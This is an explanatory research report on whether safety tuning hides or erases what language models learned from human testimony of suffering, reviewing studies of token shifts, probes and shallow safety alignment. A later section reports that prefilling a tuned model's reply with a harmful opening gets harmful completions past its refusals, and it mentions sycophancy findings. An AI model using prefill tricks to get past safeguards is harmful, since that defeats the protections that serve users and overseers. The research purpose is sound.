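# Does safety tuning hide or remove what language models learned about suffering?

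## What do models learn about suffering, and what would it mean to hide or remove it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model until it answers as an assistant, and the result is called a tuned model. Post-training includes safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse, redirect or soften certain content.

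Pretraining text includes many first-person accounts of pain, grief, illness and abuse, from forum posts to published memoirs. This report calls these accounts testimony. When asked what chronic pain is like, a tuned model typically answers like a considerate health leaflet, which is not how people in pain write. Its answers in an ordinary chat don't show whether post-training destroyed what the model learned from testimony or whether the model still has it but doesn't produce it.

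### Predicting a sufferer's next sentence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An invented example is a post on a patients' forum by a woman whose back operation left her with nerve pain: "Six years now. I plan the day around the stairs. My husband has stopped asking how it is, and". The model assigns a probability to each token that might follow that "and", and the full set of probabilities is called the token distribution. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the woman actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it consists of, in the direction that would have made the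 penalty smaller.

A model can predict some of what comes next from grammar alone, but it can do better if it registers that the writer is in pain, that this has gone on for years, and that people in her position tend to go on to write about guilt or loneliness. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that, in predicting the next word, models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that those representations then influence the prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that continuing a forum discussion requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, also at Anthropic, makes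 the same case for emotion. It points out that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration will predict the reply better.

These arguments are about what training rewards, so they do not establish that any given model tracks a bereaved or ill writer well. Establishing that requires examining the model's internals.

### Activations, and why hiding is possible at all

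Between the incoming text and the outgoing probabilities, a model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These are its internal activations. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out the last step compactly. The network turns the text so far into a final list of numbers, *h*. A table *U*, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, converts *h* into a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

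*s* = *U h*,  P(next token is *v*) = exp(*s*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*s*), with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose only three tokens could follow the woman's "and", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If post-training lowers the top score to −2, that token's probability falls to about 4 percent, and a reader who samples a few replies may never see it. But a change to *U* or the last layers could cause this drop without changing the earlier activations. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each layer's activation at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can hold much more information about the woman than the single word the reader sees.

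Researchers read a model's activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations from labelled text and tested on new text. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, used probes to test whether models detect emotion or only emotion words. Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions through situation and behaviour alone. In one, a woman's table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photograph and a small urn across from her seat. In all six models tested, three base models and their tuned counterparts, a probe separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones perfectly. Emotional vignettes scored 0.999 on the probe's scale, while neutral stories with just as much sensory detail scored 0.04, so the probe was not simply picking up rich description. Identifying the particular emotion was harder. Accuracy was 1 to 7 percent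 lower on the vignettes than on texts that contained words like "devastated", and the drop was smallest in the larger models.

The vignettes describe human suffering, though only some of the eight emotions are painful. The texts are short composed scenes, not testimony, and a single author wrote them all. Still, the urn and the plate were enough for both tuned and base models.

### How much testimony is there?

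Most commercial developers do not publish their training text, so the figures here come from open collections. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by topic and by format. By format, personal blogs make up 22.9 percent of the sample, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3 percent, and a nonfiction category that includes memoirs and obituaries 6.6 percent. By topic, health, which includes mental health, makes up 6.5 percent. Filters that select for educational text change these shares, and one of them reduces personal blogs to 16.2 percent.

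These categories allow only an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much testimony the sample contains, since none of them is specific to testimony. Wettig and colleagues found topic and format to be nearly independent, so multiplying their shares gives a rough size for each combination. Health blogs come to about 1.5 percent of the sample and health forums and comments to about 0.5 percent, together some 4 billion tokens. Much of that text will be about diet or the care of sick animals, because the health category includes nutrition and veterinary science. Accounts of bereavement or abuse, meanwhile, will often be classified under other topics, such as social life or crime.

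A second study, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026), scored the narrative features of about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens. One feature is focalization, the degree to which events are told from a particular person's perspective. Reddit, personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews and creative writing score high on it. Across the whole sample, however, the scores for perspective, inner emotion and inner thought cluster near 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so its averages do not apply to raw Dolma, where descriptions of inner life are presumably even rarer.

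Testimony is a small share of the web, but the web is very large. If testimony made up only 0.1% of a 5.9-trillion-token training run, that would be about 5.9 billion tokens, or roughly 45,000 novels.

### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the best-documented route from raw text to assistant. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate models for every stage. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining") improved their mathematics, coding and question answering, and another stage taught them to handle long documents.

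Post-training then had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning is more next-token prediction, on example replies that the model learns to imitate. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can include safety tuning in any of these steps. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

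The Olmo 3 base model is an imperfect record of what people wrote. By the published breakdown, instruction examples and reasoning traces make up about a seventh of the midtraining mix, so the base model has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text. Another 5.9 percent of that mix is Reddit material converted into question-and-answer flashcards. A post like the woman's would reach the model as a quiz item if it went through that conversion. Ettinger and colleagues also weighted their web text heavily towards science and software. The base model is still the closest available record of the testimony, but these imperfections affect every comparison between a base and a tuned model.

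What post-training does to all this material is disputed. Marks and colleagues think a base model can simulate a vast range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model could still simulate the pain patient but plays the Assistant instead. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

### Three things that go by the name of knowledge

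Talk of what a model "knows" about suffering runs together several things that tuning could affect separately.

Models learn facts about conditions and their effects, such as that opioids cause constipation and nerve pain wrecks sleep, roughly in proportion to how often those facts appear on the web. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested models on the shorthand doctors use and found that accuracy was higher for terms that appear more often in open training collections. Some shorthand hardly appears in them. "HKS", for the heel-knee-shin test of coordination, occurs 6,457 times in one set of hospital notes but in an estimated single document in Dolma. The collections also contain false medical claims, which models sometimes repeat. Medical vocabulary is a stand-in here, and the results don't directly measure what models learn from testimony, but they show that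 models learn less about things their training text rarely mentions.

Another ability is to recognise suffering and continue an account of it as a sufferer would. A model with this ability can infer from "I plan the day around the stairs" that the writer hurts, and continue in a way that another patient would find true. Knowledge of pharmacology is little help in writing about a husband who has stopped asking about the pain. Facts and recognition often work together, though. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a cheerful message from a user whose pain had vanished after taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the activation pattern they associate with "terrified" was markedly stronger in the later layers. A model would show that difference only if it connected the number with an overdose, and an overdose with danger to the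 speaker.

The last candidate is knowing what pain feels like. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has never felt pain could learn this from descriptions alone. No experiment on language models measures it, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that the emotion representations they found do not imply subjective experience. We can set this knowledge aside when asking what safety tuning removes, because no one has shown that models had it before tuning.

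### Four things that may have happened to the pain patient

Suppose a base model continues the woman's post convincingly, writing about the stairs, her marriage, and the consultant who studied the scan and never looked up. Suppose also that the tuned version of that model, when asked to describe life with nerve pain, responds with six bullet points and a suggestion to see a specialist.

The account may be *suppressed*, meaning that the tuned model still encodes what it would need to write like the woman but does not do so by default.

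Tuning may *reshape* what the model learned about suffering. The tuned model can still produce an account, but a different one. For example, ten samples from it might all end in acceptance, while ten from the base model might include rage and boredom. Some evidence suggests that post-training has this kind of effect in general. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reported that tuned models had become worse at predicting ordinary text and concentrated their probability on fewer continuations. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, measuring emotion-related activations immediately before the assistant's reply. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Most of the pattern survived, but "brooding" and "gloomy" activations increased while "playful" and "spiteful" ones decreased. These measurements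 concern the assistant's own replies, not human testimony. They also use a single set of emotion directions for both models, which assumes that each direction kept its meaning through post-training.

The account may have been *erased*, meaning that the base model had it but it can't be recovered from the tuned model without teaching it again. Or the model may have *never learned* it, in which case the base model would have failed too and safety tuning is not the cause.

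Researchers have four main ways to tell whether tuning hid or removed what a model learned. Base-model sampling gives the untuned model the opening of a text and collects its continuations. Prefilling supplies the first words of the tuned model's reply and lets the model continue. A persona prompt instructs the tuned model to answer as a particular person, such as a woman six years into nerve pain. A probe tests whether the model's activations still carry the information, regardless of how the model words its reply.

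| Outcome | Base-model samples | Tuned model, prefilled or given a persona | Probes on the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Convincing account | Account close to the base model's | Detail still readable |
| Reshaped | Convincing account | Account that differs in a consistent direction | Readable, with a shifted pattern |
| Erased | Convincing account | Generic or wrong, whatever the prompt | Nothing above chance, though the base model shows it |
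| Never learned | Generic or wrong | Generic or wrong | Nothing above chance in either model |

Real results will be less clear than the table suggests. Three of its rows depend on a working base model, and developers do not always release one. Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no public base version. Erasure is also much harder to establish than suppression. A single success with a prefilled reply counts against erasure, but even a hundred failures don't establish it, because another attempt might succeed.

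An account of suffering drawn out of a model still needs checking, because a model made to depart from its usual responses will produce something plausible whether or not it reflects anything hidden. Marks and colleagues prefilled a reply from Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude any such goal. A fluent account of nerve pain obtained the same way could likewise come from a stock patient character.

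Tuning may affect different parts of what a model learned in different ways. A tuned model might keep every fact about nerve damage but suppress the patient's voice and reshape her anger into calm acceptance. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning mainly teaches format and style, so it predicts that at least the facts will remain.

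## How much of a model's wording does tuning change?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. According to this superficial alignment hypothesis, tuning picks out one kind of text that the base model can already write, a helpful expert's answer, and leaves the rest of what the model learned in place. They reasoned that, if so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

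"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the tuned model's replies with those of commercial assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65 percent.

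Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues wanted the style of a helpful assistant, so they removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person ("I" or "my"). This filter would have removed a widow's first-person answer to a question about widowhood. If the hypothesis is right, a model tuned this way still has what it learned from widows but will rarely write like one.

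The studies that test this prediction use general questions, maths problems and harmful requests, which are all stand-ins for testimony about suffering.

### What 1,000 examples did not teach

Only 13 of Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 tuning examples showed the model how to turn down a harmful or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, complained that Zhou and colleagues never explained what would count as tuning a model "sufficiently". If 80 percent is enough, the claim that a small set of examples suffices may hold, but most developers would want a safety-tuned model to respond safely more often.

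Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the way Zhou and colleagues had measured success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems, then tested both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy wrote like a good assistant but got only 14.7 percent right, while the maths copy got 46.5 percent. Yet when they used GPT-4o to judge the replies, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 percent.

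Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted models' mistakes by type after different amounts of training. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling as the examples ran into the thousands, and accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Their results are about skills that tuning adds, so they aren't evidence that it removes anything. But they do weaken the idea that tuning changes only style. The GPT-4o result is also a reason to be cautious about judging a model's account of bereavement by which version readers prefer.

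### Comparing two models word by word

*LIMA* offered only indirect evidence on what tuning changes, since a model can learn a lot or a little from 1,000 examples. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the change directly by comparing base models with their tuned counterparts, such as Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat. They gave the tuned model a question, and it wrote a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the question and the reply up to that point, and recorded where the tuned model's next token came in the base model's ranking.

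If the token comes first in that ranking, Lin and colleagues call the position *unshifted*. If it comes second or third, the position is *marginal*, because the base model could easily have produced the token too. If it ranks lower, the position is *shifted*.

Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal and 7.8 percent were shifted. The shifted share was 5 to 7 percent across three pairs of models, and the project's web page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts*, gives a range of 5 to 8 percent. The shifted tokens were mostly connecting words, polite words and safety language, such as "However", "Thank", "Here", "sorry", "cannot" and "Remember". In a reply about the smallest dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight were at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the reply came from the base model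 and its style came from tuning.

An invented example shows how the count works. Someone asks a tuned model, "What is it like when your husband dies?" It replies, "Many people feel numb at first, but please remember that help is available." The reply has fifteen tokens, counting punctuation. Suppose the base model ranks the same token first at eleven of those positions. The table gives the other four tokens, with made-up ranks.

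| Reply so far | Tuned model's next token | Base model's top-ranked token | Rank of the tuned model's token | Type of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Many | I | 3 | Marginal |
| Many people feel | numb | that | 2 | Marginal |
| Many people feel numb at first, but | please | it | 85 | Shifted |
| …but please remember that | help | you | 2 | Marginal |

In the sentence, 73 percent of the tokens are unshifted, 20 percent are marginal and 7 percent are shifted, close to the averages that Lin and colleagues measured. The one shifted token, "please", begins the safety message, which also fits their findings.

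But "Many" affects what kind of reply this will be more than "please" does, and it counts only as marginal. On its own, the base model would most often have started with "I", and might have continued, "I kept his last voicemail for two years and then the phone company wiped it." After "Many", "people" is the obvious next word for either model, and the two agree on most of the reply from there. The comparison follows only the tuned model's reply, so it leaves out replies like the one about the voicemail.

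Ranks also hide how much probability has moved. Say the base model gave "I" 40 percent at the first position, "It" 20, "Many" 10, and all other tokens together 30. The tuned model gives "Many" 95 percent, "I" and "It" 1 percent each, and the rest 3. An opening that the base model used four times in ten now turns up once in a hundred. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, does register this. With *P* for the tuned model's probabilities and *Q* for the base model's, it is

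KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log( *P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*) ), summed over every token *v*.

It is zero where the two models agree exactly. At the first position in the example, it is about 2.0 if we treat "all other tokens" as a single token and use natural logarithms.

When Lin and colleagues plotted KL divergence against position, it was highest at the start of a reply and fell as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five. They read this as more evidence that tuning is superficial. However, part of the fall occurs because a longer reply leaves less doubt about what sort of text the base model is continuing. Lin and colleagues note that the base model can fluently answer the dog question once it is given the words "Thank you for asking! The". The concentration of change at the start of a reply matters a good deal for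 safety training, where researchers call it shallow safety alignment.

Two unrelated models would presumably agree on many tokens, because grammar and common phrases determine so many of them. Agreement at 77.7 percent of positions is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

### What goes missing from the replies

If the base model begins with "I" four times in ten and the tuned model hardly ever does, the tuned model's replies will resemble one another more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether this loss of variety is also a loss of information. They sampled replies from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat to 434 questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended ones, such as how to manage one's time better. To compare two replies to the same question, they divided the number of word stems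 the replies shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned one on the controversial questions, and 0.11 and 0.34 on the open-ended ones.

The tuned replies were also far longer, about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others, and a single one often covered what several base replies had covered separately. Most tuned replies to a controversial question presented both sides, while most base replies took one. Lake and colleagues then looked for material in the base replies that the tuned reply lacked. GPT-4 tended to rate a base reply as unhelpful when it contained a lot of such material. Some of these replies were junk, such as a block of computer data. Lake and colleagues found little sign that tuning suppresses useful information.

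Helpfulness is an awkward standard for testimony. The sentence about the voicemail answers the question but gives no advice or overview, so GPT-4 might well rate it poorly. A tuned reply could mention numbness, anger, relief and loneliness in one paragraph, and so cover ten base replies, without a line that a widow would write. By Lake and colleagues' measures, little would be missing. They also excluded subjective questions tied to a person's identity, which earlier research had linked to narrower answers from tuned models.

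Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defends preference tuning against people who dismiss it as superficial style transfer. Lambert writes that style "is intertwined with what the information is", and observes that retelling a familiar story can produce a new bestseller. The argument applies with more force to testimony, because much of what a reader learns from someone in pain comes from how that person describes it. Tuning that changes only the style of an account of grief may therefore change much of what made the account valuable.

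In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model could reproduce a tuned model's replies without further training. They gave the base model a prompt containing sample questions with the tuned model's answers. In the most successful version, they also included a short summary of the answer it was supposed to match. The overlap between the base model's replies and the tuned model's was then 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 among the tuned model's own replies. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

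The comparison slightly favors the base model, because its figure is for the closest of five attempts, while the tuned model's is an average over pairs. The summaries also gave away a lot of the content. Still, the result is good evidence that Llama 2 could already write like Llama 2 Chat before tuning. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama 2 Chat can still write like Llama 2.

### Retraining only the last step

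In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They froze all the parts of base Llama 2 that produce *h*, the final list of numbers, and trained only *U*, the table that converts *h* into token scores. They trained *U* to bring the model's token probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of Llama 2 Chat. They called anything the adjusted model gained superficial knowledge, because the model still computed *h* exactly as the base model did.

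| Test, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 | Base model | Base model with adjusted *U* | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful requests (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Grade-school maths problems solved | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |

The adjustment to *U* reproduced all of the tuned model's gains in safety, so the safety behaviour needed only a change at the last step. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models combined, the adjustment reproduced 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness and 58 percent of the gain in maths. Chen and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 LIMA examples, which are mostly harmless, and it did worse than the base model on harmful requests, scoring 0.84.

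For roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, the adjustment brought the KL divergence from the tuned model almost to zero. A gap remained later in the reply, and it can include arithmetic errors. In one example, a woman buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The adjusted model set out the three amounts as neatly as the tuned model did, but gave the total as $894 instead of the correct $694, which the tuned model wrote. The base model ranked "8" above "6" there, and the adjustment to *U* hadn't corrected that.

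The safety result supports the view that tuning can hide things without removing them. The adjusted model refuses as reliably as Llama 2 Chat, yet everything before *U* is unchanged from the base model, so it still encodes whatever the base model encoded about a bereaved writer. But Meta made Llama 2 Chat by ordinary tuning, which can alter every layer of a model. Chen and colleagues showed that reliable refusal doesn't require deep changes, though Meta's training may have made some anyway.

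### Measuring superficiality in bits

By 2026 the hypothesis had supporters and critics who were partly arguing about different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blamed undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and proposed to measure a length instead. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level:

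C(*T*, δ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* on *T* ≥ δ }.

The conditional complexity, C(*T*, δ | θ), is the same minimum for programs that can also use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them toward the program's length. Such a program might contain a prompt, training examples, or a small set of extra parameters. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

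For some tasks the programs are very short. Without any help, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. One of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. But the base Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training shortens the programs needed to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. They add that the post-training data for these models included the training sets of both the maths and the instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

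The definition makes the earlier objections much weaker. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. This fits a definition that specifies a performance level, because a short program can be enough to reach 70 percent when 95 percent needs a long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are more critical of Chen's method. Retraining *U* takes a long program and gets poor maths results for its length, and they see no reason to count only what *U* can achieve as superficial. If they are right, another short program may have been able to get the base model the 42 percent of the maths gain that the adjusted *U* failed to recover.

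The same measure could be applied to suffering, with hiding and removing as the two ends of a scale. If a one-sentence prompt gets a convincing account of widowhood out of a tuned model, tuning has hidden very little. If it takes gigabytes of widows' writing, the model is in effect learning the subject again. The effect of tuning would be the difference in length between the shortest program that works for the tuned model and the shortest that works for its base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a similar use for dangerous capabilities in models whose parameters are public.

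A task needs a scoring function, which is easy to write for arithmetic but very hard to write for an account of grief. Researchers also can't compute the shortest program in general, so they can find only upper limits on its length. Erasure therefore remains as hard to establish as before.

### A few tokens can carry most of the effect

In a blog post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compared a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, from which a good team extracts more speed over a season. On this view, post-training mostly amplifies what is already in the base model, but Lambert still called the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because the changes in behaviour are too large to be called superficial. According to the current edition of the textbook, however, the elicitation view is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, and reinforcement learning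 now takes up a growing share of the computing behind leading models. For DeepSeek R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, that share was about 5 percent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, also argue that the usual view of fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that even heavy reinforcement learning left the probabilities almost unchanged at most token positions in maths. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The probabilities barely changed at more than 98 percent of positions in one version, and at more than 83 percent in the other, which had looser limits on its training.

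Then the team swapped tokens between the models. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model scored about 8 percent and the more tightly constrained trained model about 25. The team had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token at positions where the two differed most. Fewer than 40 substitutions per solution, under 4 percent of its tokens, raised the base model's score to 25 percent. In the other direction, substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens per solution lowered the trained model's score to 8 percent. Most of these tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

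At the positions that had changed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 90 percent of the time in the tightly constrained version and over 80 percent in the other. Lin and colleagues would have classed nearly all of those positions as unshifted or marginal, so by their count the training changed almost nothing, even though it tripled the score.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same base model, which changed many more tokens, spread throughout the reply. Only some kinds of training, then, change few tokens. Developers can put safety examples into any stage of post-training, so the figures for maths may not apply to safety tuning.

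As in the competition problems, changing a few tokens of plain language can change what a passage says. "The pain was not my fault" and "The pain was my fault" differ by about one token in seven, but in an abuse survivor's account that token determines whether the survivor takes the blame. In a refusal, a few tokens can change the whole reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting a base model's reply with "I'm sorry" makes it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, including a request for help with stopping a Python program. If a tuned model opened with those words and the base model would have chosen the same tokens from there on, a sixty-token refusal might contain only three shifted tokens, or 5 percent, even though the reply would contain nothing of what the user had asked about.

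### Why a low count is compatible with erasure

The share of changed tokens cannot distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that still has it but doesn't express it. If someone erased everything a tuned model had learned from bereaved people and kept what it had learned from leaflets, it would still have an answer when asked what it is like when a husband dies. It would write "Many people feel numb at first, but please remember that help is available". The base model was also trained on plenty of leaflets, so it would rank most of those tokens first. Only 7 percent of the tokens would count as shifted, the same as for a tuned model that could have written about the voicemail but didn't.

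Lin and colleagues' evidence that knowledge survives tuning comes from replies that contain that knowledge. When Llama 2 Chat writes "Chihuahua", for example, tuning plainly hasn't removed its knowledge of the breed. An assistant's usual answer about grief contains no testimony, so it doesn't provide the same kind of evidence that testimony survives.

It would help to run the comparison in reverse, by giving both models sentences that widows have written and measuring how much probability each assigns to the next word. *Predicting vs. Acting* ran a similar test on ordinary text and found that tuned models were worse at prediction. But a drop in probability is ambiguous too, because a model that had only learned to avoid the first person would also do worse.

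Researchers can learn more by comparing the two models' internal workings. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B component by component to study a different fault, the tendency to go along with a user's stated opinion about the answer to a question. Post-training left the components that retrieve the answer essentially unchanged and strengthened the ones that carry the user's opinion. Although the subject is far from grief, this is the kind of finding needed here because it separates what the tuned model still retrieves from what it writes.

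## Why does safety training act mainly on the opening of a reply?

Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most at the start of a reply, but they averaged over questions of all kinds. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) studied requests that developers want models to refuse. They call current models' safety alignment shallow, meaning that safety training changes the token distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a refusal. The requests concern crime and other harms, so the findings are only indirect evidence about testimony about suffering, as is almost all the evidence on this question.

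Tuned models begin their refusals in very few ways. Given 330 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a tuned version of Google's Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested how much these openings matter by giving the same instructions to the base models and starting each reply with the first words of a refusal. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished reply was harmful.

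| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When the first five words of a refusal were supplied, the base models looked almost as safe as the tuned ones. People who start by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it, and the base models had learned this in pretraining. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal likely at the start and relying on the base model to continue it. The same shortcut probably exists for comfort, because a base model has been trained on many replies that begin "I'm sorry you're going through this" and could finish one without tuning.

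### What prefilling measures

Qi and colleagues then checked whether tuned models take the shortcut. They needed text that a tuned model would hardly ever write, so they collected harmful answers to the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They fed each answer *y* to a tuned model and its base model, and at every position *k* computed

KL( *p*_tuned(· | *x*, *y* before *k*) ‖ *p*_base(· | *x*, *y* before *k*) ),

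where *x* is the instruction. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. A divergence of 0.5 is still a real difference, so "mainly" is the right word.

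Unlike Lin and colleagues' comparison, this one covers text that the tuned model avoids. Even on this text, after the first few tokens, the two models make similar predictions about what comes next.

Researchers can test whether this similarity shows up in what the tuned model writes by prefilling, which means writing the opening of the reply themselves. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. A model may almost never produce a certain reply because the opening is very unlikely, even if the rest is likely given that opening. Prefilling removes the opening's probability from the calculation, so the samples show only how the model continues.

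When Llama 2 Chat's reply was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce a harmful reply 42.1 percent of the time. The rate was 51.5 percent after ten tokens, 56.1 after twenty and 57.0 after forty, compared with almost zero without prefilling. Safety training of this kind therefore gives little protection against anyone who can control how a reply begins. Researchers studying testimony can use prefilling to measure what a tuned model would write after an opening it would almost never produce in a chat, such as a patient's first blunt sentence about her pain.

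### What a reward does to a blunt account

Reinforcement learning offers a case where the effect can be worked out exactly. If training did nothing but raise the reward, as the score for a reply is called, the best possible model would give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers commonly prevent it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

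E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β KL( *p* ‖ *p*₀ ),

where *p*₀ is the starting model, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, E is the average over replies drawn from *p*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

*p**(*y* | *x*) = *p*₀(*y* | *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *y*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

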